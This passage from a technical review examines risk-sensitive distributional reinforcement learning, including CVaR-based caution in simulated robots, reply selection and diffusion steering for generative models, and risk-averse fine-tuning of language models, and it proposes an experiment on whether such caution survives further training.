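| 1 | 76% | 3% | 21% | 73% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 7% | 15% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 9% | 15% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Set by distance | 81% | 4% | 15% | 74% |

In the first study, the boat hit fewer obstacles at the stricter levels, but at 0.25 it avoided them by leaving the test area on 29% of runs. Lin and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. The training set-up probably contributed. Training episodes ended only with a collision, arrival at the goal or 1,000 steps, so training gave the critic no basis for predicting a bad return for leaving the area.

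The separate rule may also have made the boat too cautious, as in the stop-or-go example, because the critic's estimates were based on the boat steering boldly once it was between the obstacles.

The two studies' results are nearly the same at level 1 but differ greatly at 0.25. Both count leaving the area as a failure, so the way they count failures does not explain the gap. Lin and colleagues tested a single network, picked at random from thirty, and it may have been better than most. Two critics can also predict similar averages but different values for the worst quarter of outcomes, where each had fewer examples to learn from. If that is the reason, developers can't assume that a critic that performs well at level 1 will also perform well at lower levels.

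*Distributional Reinforcement Learning based Integrated Decision Making and Control* (Lin, Szenher and colleagues, 2024) extends the group's earlier work to continuous thrust commands and the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, again in simulation.

### Treating the weights as uncertain

Zhang and colleagues argue that any single CVaR level is a poor choice when a robot sees only part of the danger. Their agent, PAIQN, doesn't commit itself to one weighting of the quantiles. It considers every weighting that is close enough to equal weights and judges each action by the least favourable one:

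Q_ρ(s,a) = min over w of Σₖ wₖ Z_τₖ(s,a), subject to Σₖ wₖ ln(K wₖ) ≤ ρ

Here K is the number of quantiles, and the weights wₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. The sum in the constraint is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At ρ = 0 the weights must be equal, so the agent is risk-neutral. Otherwise the worst weights are proportional to e^(−λZ), so they grow smoothly as the predicted return falls. The program searches for the λ at which the divergence equals ρ. This takes about 12 milliseconds per decision.

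The rule is much milder than the CVaR levels in the boat experiments. With PAIQN's 64 quantiles, the gamble in the running example has a mean of about 5.9. The boat's setting of ρ = 0.005 lowers this to about 5.1, so the agent would still choose the gamble over the safe 4. It would switch to the safe option at a ρ of about 0.026. The drone's setting of ρ = 0.0001 gives the gamble a value of about 5.8, which is almost risk-neutral.

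Early in training, PAIQN also draws random weights for each decision and uses them to choose both the agent's action and the next action in the critic's target. Their influence fades quickly, and by step 50,000 they can shift no more than about a tenth of the total weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the error these random weights cause in the average returns disappears as their influence fades. As with Lyu and Amato's fading distortion, the final critic should therefore predict a nearly risk-neutral continuation, and nearly all the caution should come from the deployment rule.

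On the hardest boat setting, PAIQN succeeded on 86.7% of runs with its robust rule and 82.7% with the plain mean, a difference of about six runs out of 150. Ordinary IQN reached 73.3% with the plain mean, so most of PAIQN's improvement over it came from training. At CVaR level 0.25, the same PAIQN network succeeded on only 8.7% of runs.

The drone results support the same conclusion. PAIQN succeeded on 84.3% of flights with the robust rule and 84.0% with the mean, compared with 70.2% for ordinary IQN at its best fixed level. The collision rate was 7.0% with the robust rule and 6.2% for ordinary IQN, so the extra successes came from flights that would otherwise have run out of time. ART-IQN's adaptive rule succeeded on 68.7% of flights, so it also failed to beat the best fixed level. All of these tests were simulations, and Zhang and colleagues list trials on physical robots as future work.

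### Caution that relaxes with experience

The methods so far set the level by hand, by the distance to obstacles or from the predicted returns. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tied it to how unfamiliar the agent's situation is. Their method, ARA, adds two small networks. One has random weights that never change. The other trains to reproduce the first one's output in every state the agent visits. Its error u is large in new states and shrinks as the agent returns to them. The CVaR level is then

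α = e^(−u)

after the program has scaled u by its running average. In a completely familiar state u is near 0 and α is near 1, so the agent is risk-neutral. At u = 1 the level is about 0.37, and at u = 2 it is about 0.14.

ARA extended the actor-critic method DSAC. The risk level affected only the actor's training, so the caution ended up in the actor's weights.

The main safety test was a simulated two-legged robot that had to cross rough ground without falling. Over five training runs, ARA fell less often than every other agent at every stage of training. By the end, the risk-neutral agent failed four times as often as ARA, and the agents with fixed CVaR levels failed seven times as often. ARA's average return was close to the others', though the agents fixed at 0.5 and 0.75 earned somewhat more. ARA's risk level dropped at first, as the robot reached new states, then rose slowly as the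 robot learned to walk, and levelled off when new obstacles appeared.

Schubert and colleagues motivate their method with a smaller experiment that does change the risk level after training. An agent in a grid world had to cross a gap in a field of lava while wind turned it off course. They computed the value function for a light south wind, then tried CVaR levels in steps of 0.1 under other winds. In an east wind, the failure rate ranged from 34% at the best level to 49% at the worst, and the best level varied between winds with no pattern. They conclude that no fixed level suits every condition. But each rate comes from only 100 episodes, and ten identical agents with a true failure rate of 44% would show a spread of about 15 percentage points by chance, which matches the observed spread.

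ARA takes more risks over time, which could be a loss of caution or a sign of learning, depending on what the caution was for. An agent that doesn't know whether a surface is slippery has good reason to walk carefully, but that reason is gone once it has walked there a thousand times. A designer who wanted caution as protection against the agent's ignorance would consider the change correct learning.

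Practice doesn't reduce the known chance of a loss, though, which stays at one fifth in the running example. An agent that applied ARA's formula at decision time would refuse the gamble while u was above about 0.41, where α is two thirds, and accept it once u fell below that, even if its critic had predicted the loss correctly from the start. A designer who wanted protection against the loss itself would see that protection erode. This happens because ARA uses uncertainty from the agent's lack of experience to decide how much weight to give to uncertainty from the randomness of the outcome.

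Familiarity is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. The error u falls with every visit to a state, so a state can look safe before its first rare disaster. But states that the agent avoids stay unfamiliar, so it tends to remain cautious about them. Schubert and colleagues rely on this, since a trained agent rarely visits the states where it would fail.

A designer could have both kinds of protection by lowering the ceiling, for example with α = 0.25e^(−u). The agent would then apply CVaR at level 0.25 in familiar states and at a stricter level in new ones. The designer would also have to decide whether the novelty network keeps learning during later training. If it does, more states will become familiar and the level will rise towards its ceiling, even if the formula and the return predictions stay the same. Freezing the network would prevent this, but the agent would then keep treating states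 as new long after it had learned about them.

### The missing experiment

Most of these studies fix the network and vary the risk level, and they show that this parameter can change an agent's behavior, sometimes very strongly. To test whether caution lasts, researchers would have to train a distributional critic with a risk rule, continue training it for average return with the risk level fixed, and then measure its caution again. No published study appears to have done this.

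The closest evidence comes from Greenberg and colleagues' guarded maze, where the short path has the better average return and the long path has the better CVaR. Agents trained at a strict risk level from the start soon had nothing to learn from, because their worst 5% of runs all consisted of staying put and had the same return of −32. Starting at a mild level and tightening it later let the agents discover the long path, but it also left them less risk-averse, and they no longer preferred the long path to the short one. Oversampling the dangerous conditions restored that preference. Training with little caution can therefore affect how an agent behaves after the risk level changes. But in this experiment the mild training came first and the caution was in the policy's weights, so the results don't show what would happen with a separate rule applied at decision time.

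A direct test needs a task where caution lowers average return. Otherwise, caution might persist only because it raises average return, as it did for the drone and the walking robot. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022) reports another example of this. In a simulated navigation task, agents trained for a cautious Wang objective received an average reward of 17.9, while agents trained for average reward received 15.6.

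The running example can serve as an experiment if the safe payment is drawn uniformly from −10 to 10 on each trial and the agent sees it before choosing. A risk-neutral agent should gamble whenever the payment is below 6, for an average return of 6.4. An agent using CVaR at level 0.25 should gamble only when the payment is below −6, for an average return of 2.8. The payment at which the agent is indifferent therefore measures its caution, from 6 for the risk-neutral agent to −6 for the CVaR agent.

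*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured risk attitudes by mapping where agents were indifferent between a certain and a risky option. Its nominally risk-neutral agent was slightly risk-averse, probably because of noisy exploration during training. A test of whether caution persists after the risk level changes should therefore include an agent trained for average return from the start, as a baseline for neutral behaviour.

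The test would compare three agents that begin with copies of the same accurate critic and make the same cautious choices:

1. The first keeps its CVaR rule, and its critic continues with prediction training only.
2. The second also keeps the rule, but its critic goes through return training.
3. The third has an actor that learned its caution from the CVaR of the critic's predictions. Its actor now trains for average return, while its critic continues with prediction training.

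A second copy of each agent should continue its original training for the same number of steps, since extra training alone might change its choices. The first agent should also run twice, once on data that cover both actions equally and once on data from its own choices, because it could lose its caution if losses disappear from the data. Each version needs many training runs because the boat results varied so much between critics.

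The researchers would record the indifference point, the accuracy of the critic's low quantiles and the average return before, during and after the second phase. In the gamble, they can compare the critic's quantiles with the true ones. In a larger task, such as the guarded maze, they would have to send the agent down each path, including the one it avoids. With about 475 runs per path, they could measure a 5% frequency with a standard error of one percentage point.

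If the reasoning about the running example is right, the second phase should end roughly as follows:

| Agent | Indifference point | Critic's low quantiles | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with prediction training | stays near −6 | accurate, if the data include losses | about 2.8 |
| Rule trained through | rises towards 6 | wrong | approaches 6.4 |
| Cautious actor | rises towards 6 | accurate | approaches 6.4 |

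The first row follows partly from arithmetic, because an accurate critic and an unchanged rule must produce the same choices. It is unclear, though, whether a real network stays accurate about an action its agent seldom takes. The second row is less certain, because weights shared by many predictions might limit the distortion or spread it to payments where it does harm.

The researchers should finish by changing the risk level on each trained agent, as the robot studies did. For the first agent, moving from 0.25 to 1 should shift the indifference point from −6 to 6. The second agent would also respond. If training has moved only the lowest quarter of its predictions, by the same amount at every payment, its indifference point would rise from 6 to 9. At level 1, it would therefore reject a guaranteed 8 for a gamble that averages 6. An engineer who checked only that a higher level made the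 agent bolder would miss this error.

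## Decision-time caution in language and diffusion models

An Atari agent can score every joystick position before it moves, but a language model has far too many possible replies to score them all. It can instead generate a few and use a risk rule to choose among them. Its caution then depends on which replies it generates, which neither the critic nor the risk rule controls.

### Choosing among proposals

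The method carries over to a generative model in three steps:

1. The model, here called the generator, produces K proposals, which may be complete replies or next steps in a plan.
2. A distributional critic predicts a return distribution for each proposal.
3. The risk rule computes CVaR, or another measure, for each distribution, and the agent uses the proposal with the highest value.

The closest published example for language models is *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A fixed generator writes several replies to a prompt, and the program picks one without any retraining. The risk comes from disagreement between readers, since a reply that most people like may still annoy a minority. The rule ranks replies by

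V(y) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βR)]

where R is the satisfaction of a randomly chosen reader with reply y, and β sets the caution. This is the exponential-utility formula again. It also equals the worst average satisfaction that an adversary could produce by reweighting the readers, if the adversary pays a penalty for moving away from the true weights.

Suppose every reader gives reply A a score of 7, while 80% of readers give reply B a 9 and the rest give it a 3. Reply B has the higher average, 7.8, but with β = 1 its value is about 4.6, so the rule picks A.

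As with any exponential utility, the choice depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a developer replaces the reward model, the network that predicts human ratings, with one whose scores are ten times smaller. Reply B is then worth about 0.75 and reply A 0.7, so the rule picks B unless the developer also raises β.

Replies rarely have several ratings, so the method estimates disagreement from how much a reward model's scores vary under small perturbations. It therefore has no critic that learns return distributions from experience. In the reported tests, it reduced disagreement and improved the worst results while keeping average quality competitive.

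### When the proposals change

The analysis in *DARC* treats the set of candidates as fixed. Further training of the generator can change that set, which can remove the agent's caution even if the critic stays accurate and the rule stays the same.

Suppose each proposal is either the safe action of the running example, which pays 4, or the gamble, which averages 6. The agent uses CVaR at level 0.25, so it picks a safe proposal whenever there is one. If each of eight independent proposals is safe with probability p, the chance that at least one is safe is

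1 − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance that a proposal is safe | Chance of a safe one among eight | Average return | Proposals needed for a 94% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | 4.1 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 4.9 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 5.8 | 280 |

As p falls from 0.3 to 0.01, the agent goes from almost always playing safe to almost always gambling. Its average return rises, so training for average return favours this change.

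The strength of the pressure depends on what the developers reward. If they train the generator on the return of each proposal separately, as in ordinary training without a selection step, each percentage point moved from safe proposals to gambles raises the average return by 0.02. If they reward only the proposal that the rule selects, the generator gains from gambles only when all eight proposals are gambles. At p = 0.9, that happens about once in 100 million decisions, so training would have almost no such cases to learn from. At p = 0.3, it happens in about 6% of decisions, often enough for the shift to begin.

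Developers can detect the shift by counting the safe proposals. Over 100 decisions with eight proposals each, the expected count falls from 240 to 8. A calibration test would not reveal the shift, because the critic correctly predicts the return of every gamble. A stricter CVaR level would not help either, because the rule has to choose from options that are all gambles.

Generating more proposals takes a lot of computation and exposes the agent to more of the critic's mistakes. Suppose the critic misses the danger in 1% of gambles and ranks those above every safe proposal. With eight proposals and p = 0.3, the chance that the set contains such a gamble is about 5%. With 280 proposals and p = 0.01, it is about 94%. Extra proposals also help less than in the table if the generator's proposals resemble one another. If all its proposals are safe for 30% of prompts and none are for the rest,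 the chance of a safe option is 30% however many proposals it makes.

A better remedy is to include a safe option in every set, such as a refusal or a request for human approval. Developers could also keep a frozen copy of the old generator and add eight of its proposals to every set. This would keep the chance of a safe option at 94% or more on the same kinds of prompt, but generation would take roughly twice as much compute.

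*DARC* has an optional limit on the risk of a reply, measured by the gap between the reply's average score and its value V. If every candidate exceeds the limit, the program removes the limit and considers all of them. A designer who wants the program to remain cautious in that case would have it refuse or ask for help instead.

### Steering a diffusion planner

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image or other output remains. A risk rule can therefore influence the output during these steps, instead of choosing between finished candidates.

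*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) applies a risk measure when planning from a fixed dataset. The diffusion model generates the next 32 states for the agent to pass through, and a separate network infers the action that leads to the first. A distributional critic predicts quantiles of the return from a plan that is still partly noise. At each denoising step, the program computes how small changes to the plan would alter the CVaR of that return, then moves the plan in the direction that raises it.

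This gradient passes through the risk rule, as in return training, but it changes the plan rather than the critic's weights. The operator can choose cautious, neutral or risk-seeking behaviour by changing only the risk measure and its level. Gong reports higher average and worst-case returns and fewer safety violations than earlier methods on simulated robots and a navigation task.

The critic learns from the total rewards in the dataset, so the risk level affects only the decision rule, not the critic's training targets or data. The drawback, as in the stop-or-go example, is that the critic's predictions are based on later choices being made by whoever collected the data, whereas the agent replans at every step. If the data come from someone who usually gambled, the agent may avoid a path that it would have followed safely.

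The proposal problem can also affect the planner. The rule adds a push to each denoising step the planner produces, so if later training moves those steps towards riskier plans, the same push may no longer be enough. The experiments do not include such training.

### Risk-averse sampling from a frozen image model

Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, published the most detailed mathematical treatment in October 2026. They leave a pretrained diffusion model unchanged and steer its sampling towards outputs with low cost. In slightly different notation from theirs, the steered sampling process π minimises

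(1 − λ) E[c] + λ CVaR_α[c] + ω KL(π‖μ)

Here c is the cost of the finished output, and CVaR_α is the average cost of the costliest fraction α of outputs. λ sets the balance between the overall average cost and the tail. The last term penalises π for departing from the pretrained process μ, with strength ω.

In this objective, each finished image has a definite cost, and the risk comes from uncertainty about which image the sampler will produce. This differs from the running example, where Gong's critic predicts a range of returns for a single plan.

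As with the running threshold for static CVaR, the problem becomes an ordinary average once a threshold b is fixed. The adjusted cost of an output x is

c_b(x) = (1 − λ) c(x) + λ ( b + (c(x) − b)₊ / α )

With λ = 1 and α = 0.2, costs below b no longer matter, and each unit of cost above b counts five times. The method then needs a value function for every stage of denoising:

V_t(x_t) = −ω ln E[ e^(−c_b(x₀)/ω) | x_t ]

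Here x_t is the partly denoised output, x₀ is the finished one, and the average is over the ways the pretrained model might finish it. At each denoising step, the sampler draws several candidates from the frozen model and favours those with a low V. A one-dimensional search finds the best threshold. The objective may have several low points, so the search can settle on the wrong one. Liang and Yu therefore add a quadratic penalty, which leaves only one low point if it is strong enough. In their tests on artificial data they used a strength of 0.02, far below the 6.25 that would guarantee a single low point in general.

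Here the caution is built into the learned value functions, whose training targets contain λ, α and b, rather than added by applying a CVaR formula to a neutral critic. An engineer who wants a different level of caution can keep the image model but needs to train new value functions.

The guarantee limits the total variation distance between the sampler's output and the ideal output, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any event. With high probability, this distance is at most

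(e^(ξ/2) / 2ω) √T ε_v + λ ε_b / (4ωα)

where T is the number of denoising steps, and ε_v and ε_b are the errors in the value functions and the threshold. If the costs span a range R, then ξ = (2R/ω)(1 − λ + λ/α). Both errors shrink as the number of training samples grows.

The bound can be very loose. With λ = 1, α = 0.2, ω = 1, R = 1 and 50 steps, the value error is multiplied by about 525. Since the distance cannot exceed 1, the guarantee is informative only if that error is below about 0.002. Doubling the range of costs raises the multiplier to about 78,000. The proof also assumes bounded costs, a simple class of value functions that contains the correct one, and exact sampling from the adjusted probabilities. The experiments used neural networks and a limited number of candidates per step, so the guarantee does not cover them directly. Liang and Yu leave the effect of using finitely many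 candidates to future work.

They tested the method on artificial data with extreme outliers and on images of a cat from Stable Diffusion v1.5, which they scored for how well the files compress and for how attractive the images look:

| Measure | Pretrained model | Risk-neutral steering | CVaR steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data: average cost (lower is better) | 2.37 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Artificial data: CVaR of cost (lower is better) | 8.38 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
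| Compressibility: average reward (higher is better) | −96.0 | −73.0 | −67.1 |
| Compressibility: tail average (higher is better) | −123.4 | −89.7 | −78.4 |
| Attractiveness: average reward (higher is better) | 5.88 | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Attractiveness: tail average (higher is better) | 5.46 | 5.52 | 5.53 |

The tail results improved in every test, although only slightly for attractiveness. The averages improved too, though the objective does not guarantee this. The improvements may be partly due to CVaR steering being stronger, since it multiplies high costs by five while the penalty for leaving the pretrained model stays the same. Liang and Yu partly address this by varying ω on the artificial data. CVaR steering had the thinner tail at every setting they tried and gave a better trade-off between the tail and closeness to the pretrained model.

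The guarantee is relative to the frozen pretrained model. The ideal output distribution is proportional to that model's probabilities multiplied by e^(−c_b/ω), where c_b is the adjusted cost. If ω = 1 and safe outputs have an adjusted cost 3 lower than unsafe ones, steering multiplies the odds of a safe output by about 20. If the pretrained model produces safe outputs 30% of the time, the steered sampler produces them 90% of the time. If fine-tuning reduced the model's rate of safe outputs to 1%, the same steering would raise it only to 17%. The sampler could match its new target distribution perfectly and still be much less safe, because fine-tuning the model also changes the target. The experiments do not include any such fine-tuning.

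### A distributional critic that serves only training

Training a language model with a distributional critic does not necessarily make it cautious at decision time. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) uses such a critic to make reinforcement learning less sensitive to noisy rewards. For each token, the small unit of text the model writes at one step, the critic predicts the quantiles of the return. The training loss is meant to narrow the lower tail, which may contain false penalties, and widen the upper tail to encourage exploration.

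Much less of this reaches the actor, the model that writes the text. The algorithm computes a separate advantage at each quantile level, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted, and then trains the actor on the average across all levels. Because the calculation only adds and subtracts, the result is the same as if the algorithm had used the critic's mean from the start. The shape of the predicted tails can therefore affect the actor only by changing the means the critic learns.

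In this method, the critic never ranks or selects finished replies, and the actor can generate replies without it. Developers can therefore discard the critic at deployment, which leaves no risk rule in place. Keeping the critic and adding CVaR afterwards would be risky, because some terms of the critic's loss favour particular tail shapes whether or not they match the returns.

The results also don't measure caution, that is, whether the model avoids rare bad outcomes. After training on science questions, the model's average accuracy across science and mathematics tests was 39.6%, compared with 37.3% for PPO, a standard algorithm with an ordinary critic. In customer dialogues with noisy rewards, it reached 86.8%, compared with 85.2% for PPO and 86.3% for the baseline model. These figures suggest that the critic helped training.

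### Caution in a language model's weights

A language model can also be trained to be cautious itself, without a separate rule. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for CVaR at a fixed level and finds that the model earns more reward than the alternatives on the least favourable prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the risk level to the model as an input, so an operator can adjust it without retraining. As with the navigation robots, the operator then chooses among behaviours the model learned in training.

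In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues (the group that studied high-stakes gambles, not the developers of PAIQN) published the clearest figures on trained caution. They used several methods to make the open-weight model Qwen3-8B risk-averse about small prizes, then offered it choices with astronomically large ones:

| Method | Choices of the safe option |
|---|---|
| No risk training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
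| The same, with some questions whose options tie | about 70% |
| Preference training on pairs of answers | 52% |
| Steering vector | 39% |

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a network's internal activations while the network runs. Like a risk rule, it leaves the weights unchanged, and an operator can switch it off. But there is no formula for how cautious it makes the model, and later training could change its effect.

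The benchmark states every probability and payoff and defines the safe option as the one an exponential utility function prefers, so a program that applied the function to those numbers would always choose it. The trained models choose it much less often, but they can attempt decisions with unstated odds, where a separate rule would need a critic to estimate the odds.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model that scored suitably risk-averse reasoning higher in 99.6% of pairs. Such a model could rank a generator's proposals. If its errors were independent, it would rank one safe proposal above seven risky ones about 97% of the time. Like CVaR, it would not help if the generator proposed nothing safe. The researchers tested whether caution extends to larger stakes, other models and other kinds of prize, but they report no test of whether it persists after further training for reward.

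Dhoot and colleagues compared their character training with these methods in September 2026. In character training, the model wrote answers to open-ended questions, and a frozen copy with the risk-averse description in its prompt supplied the training signal. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the versions trained on worked answers or pairs. When the questions listed no options, the versions trained on worked answers or pairs often staked their whole budget on the gamble. The advantage of character training did not extend to the two Gemma models, and the larger one became so cautious that it refused gambles it should have accepted.

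The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the original network, so an engineer could remove this caution by detaching the adapter, even though the caution is stored in weights. If developers trained the adapter further for reward, or merged it into the network and trained the whole, nothing would specifically prevent that training from weakening the caution. The study measured the models right after character training and did not test this.

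*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared models from different stages of training. On a standard questionnaire about financial risk, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly lower than the pretrained versions (25.6 against 27.8 for Llama, and 22.7 against 26.9 for Qwen), although all four scores counted as average risk tolerance. The models differed more in consistency, with the best-fitting utility function predicting 94% of the instruction-tuned Llama model's choices but only 70% of the pretrained model's.

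Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not give the models a chosen attitude to risk, but preference training made them match it in roughly 85% to 98% of new choices. On a questionnaire covering finance, health, ethics and leisure, the models' attitudes changed much less outside finance. Wang and colleagues compared separately released models and tested their own models right after training, so they did not follow a risk-averse model through further training for reward.

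Later training can also make a model more cautious. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty systematically increased risk aversion. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. The added caution persisted when prompts discouraged it, but further training would be a stronger test because it changes the model's weights. If a generator behaves the same way, safety training might increase its share of safe proposals, and later training for something like trading profit might reduce that share again.
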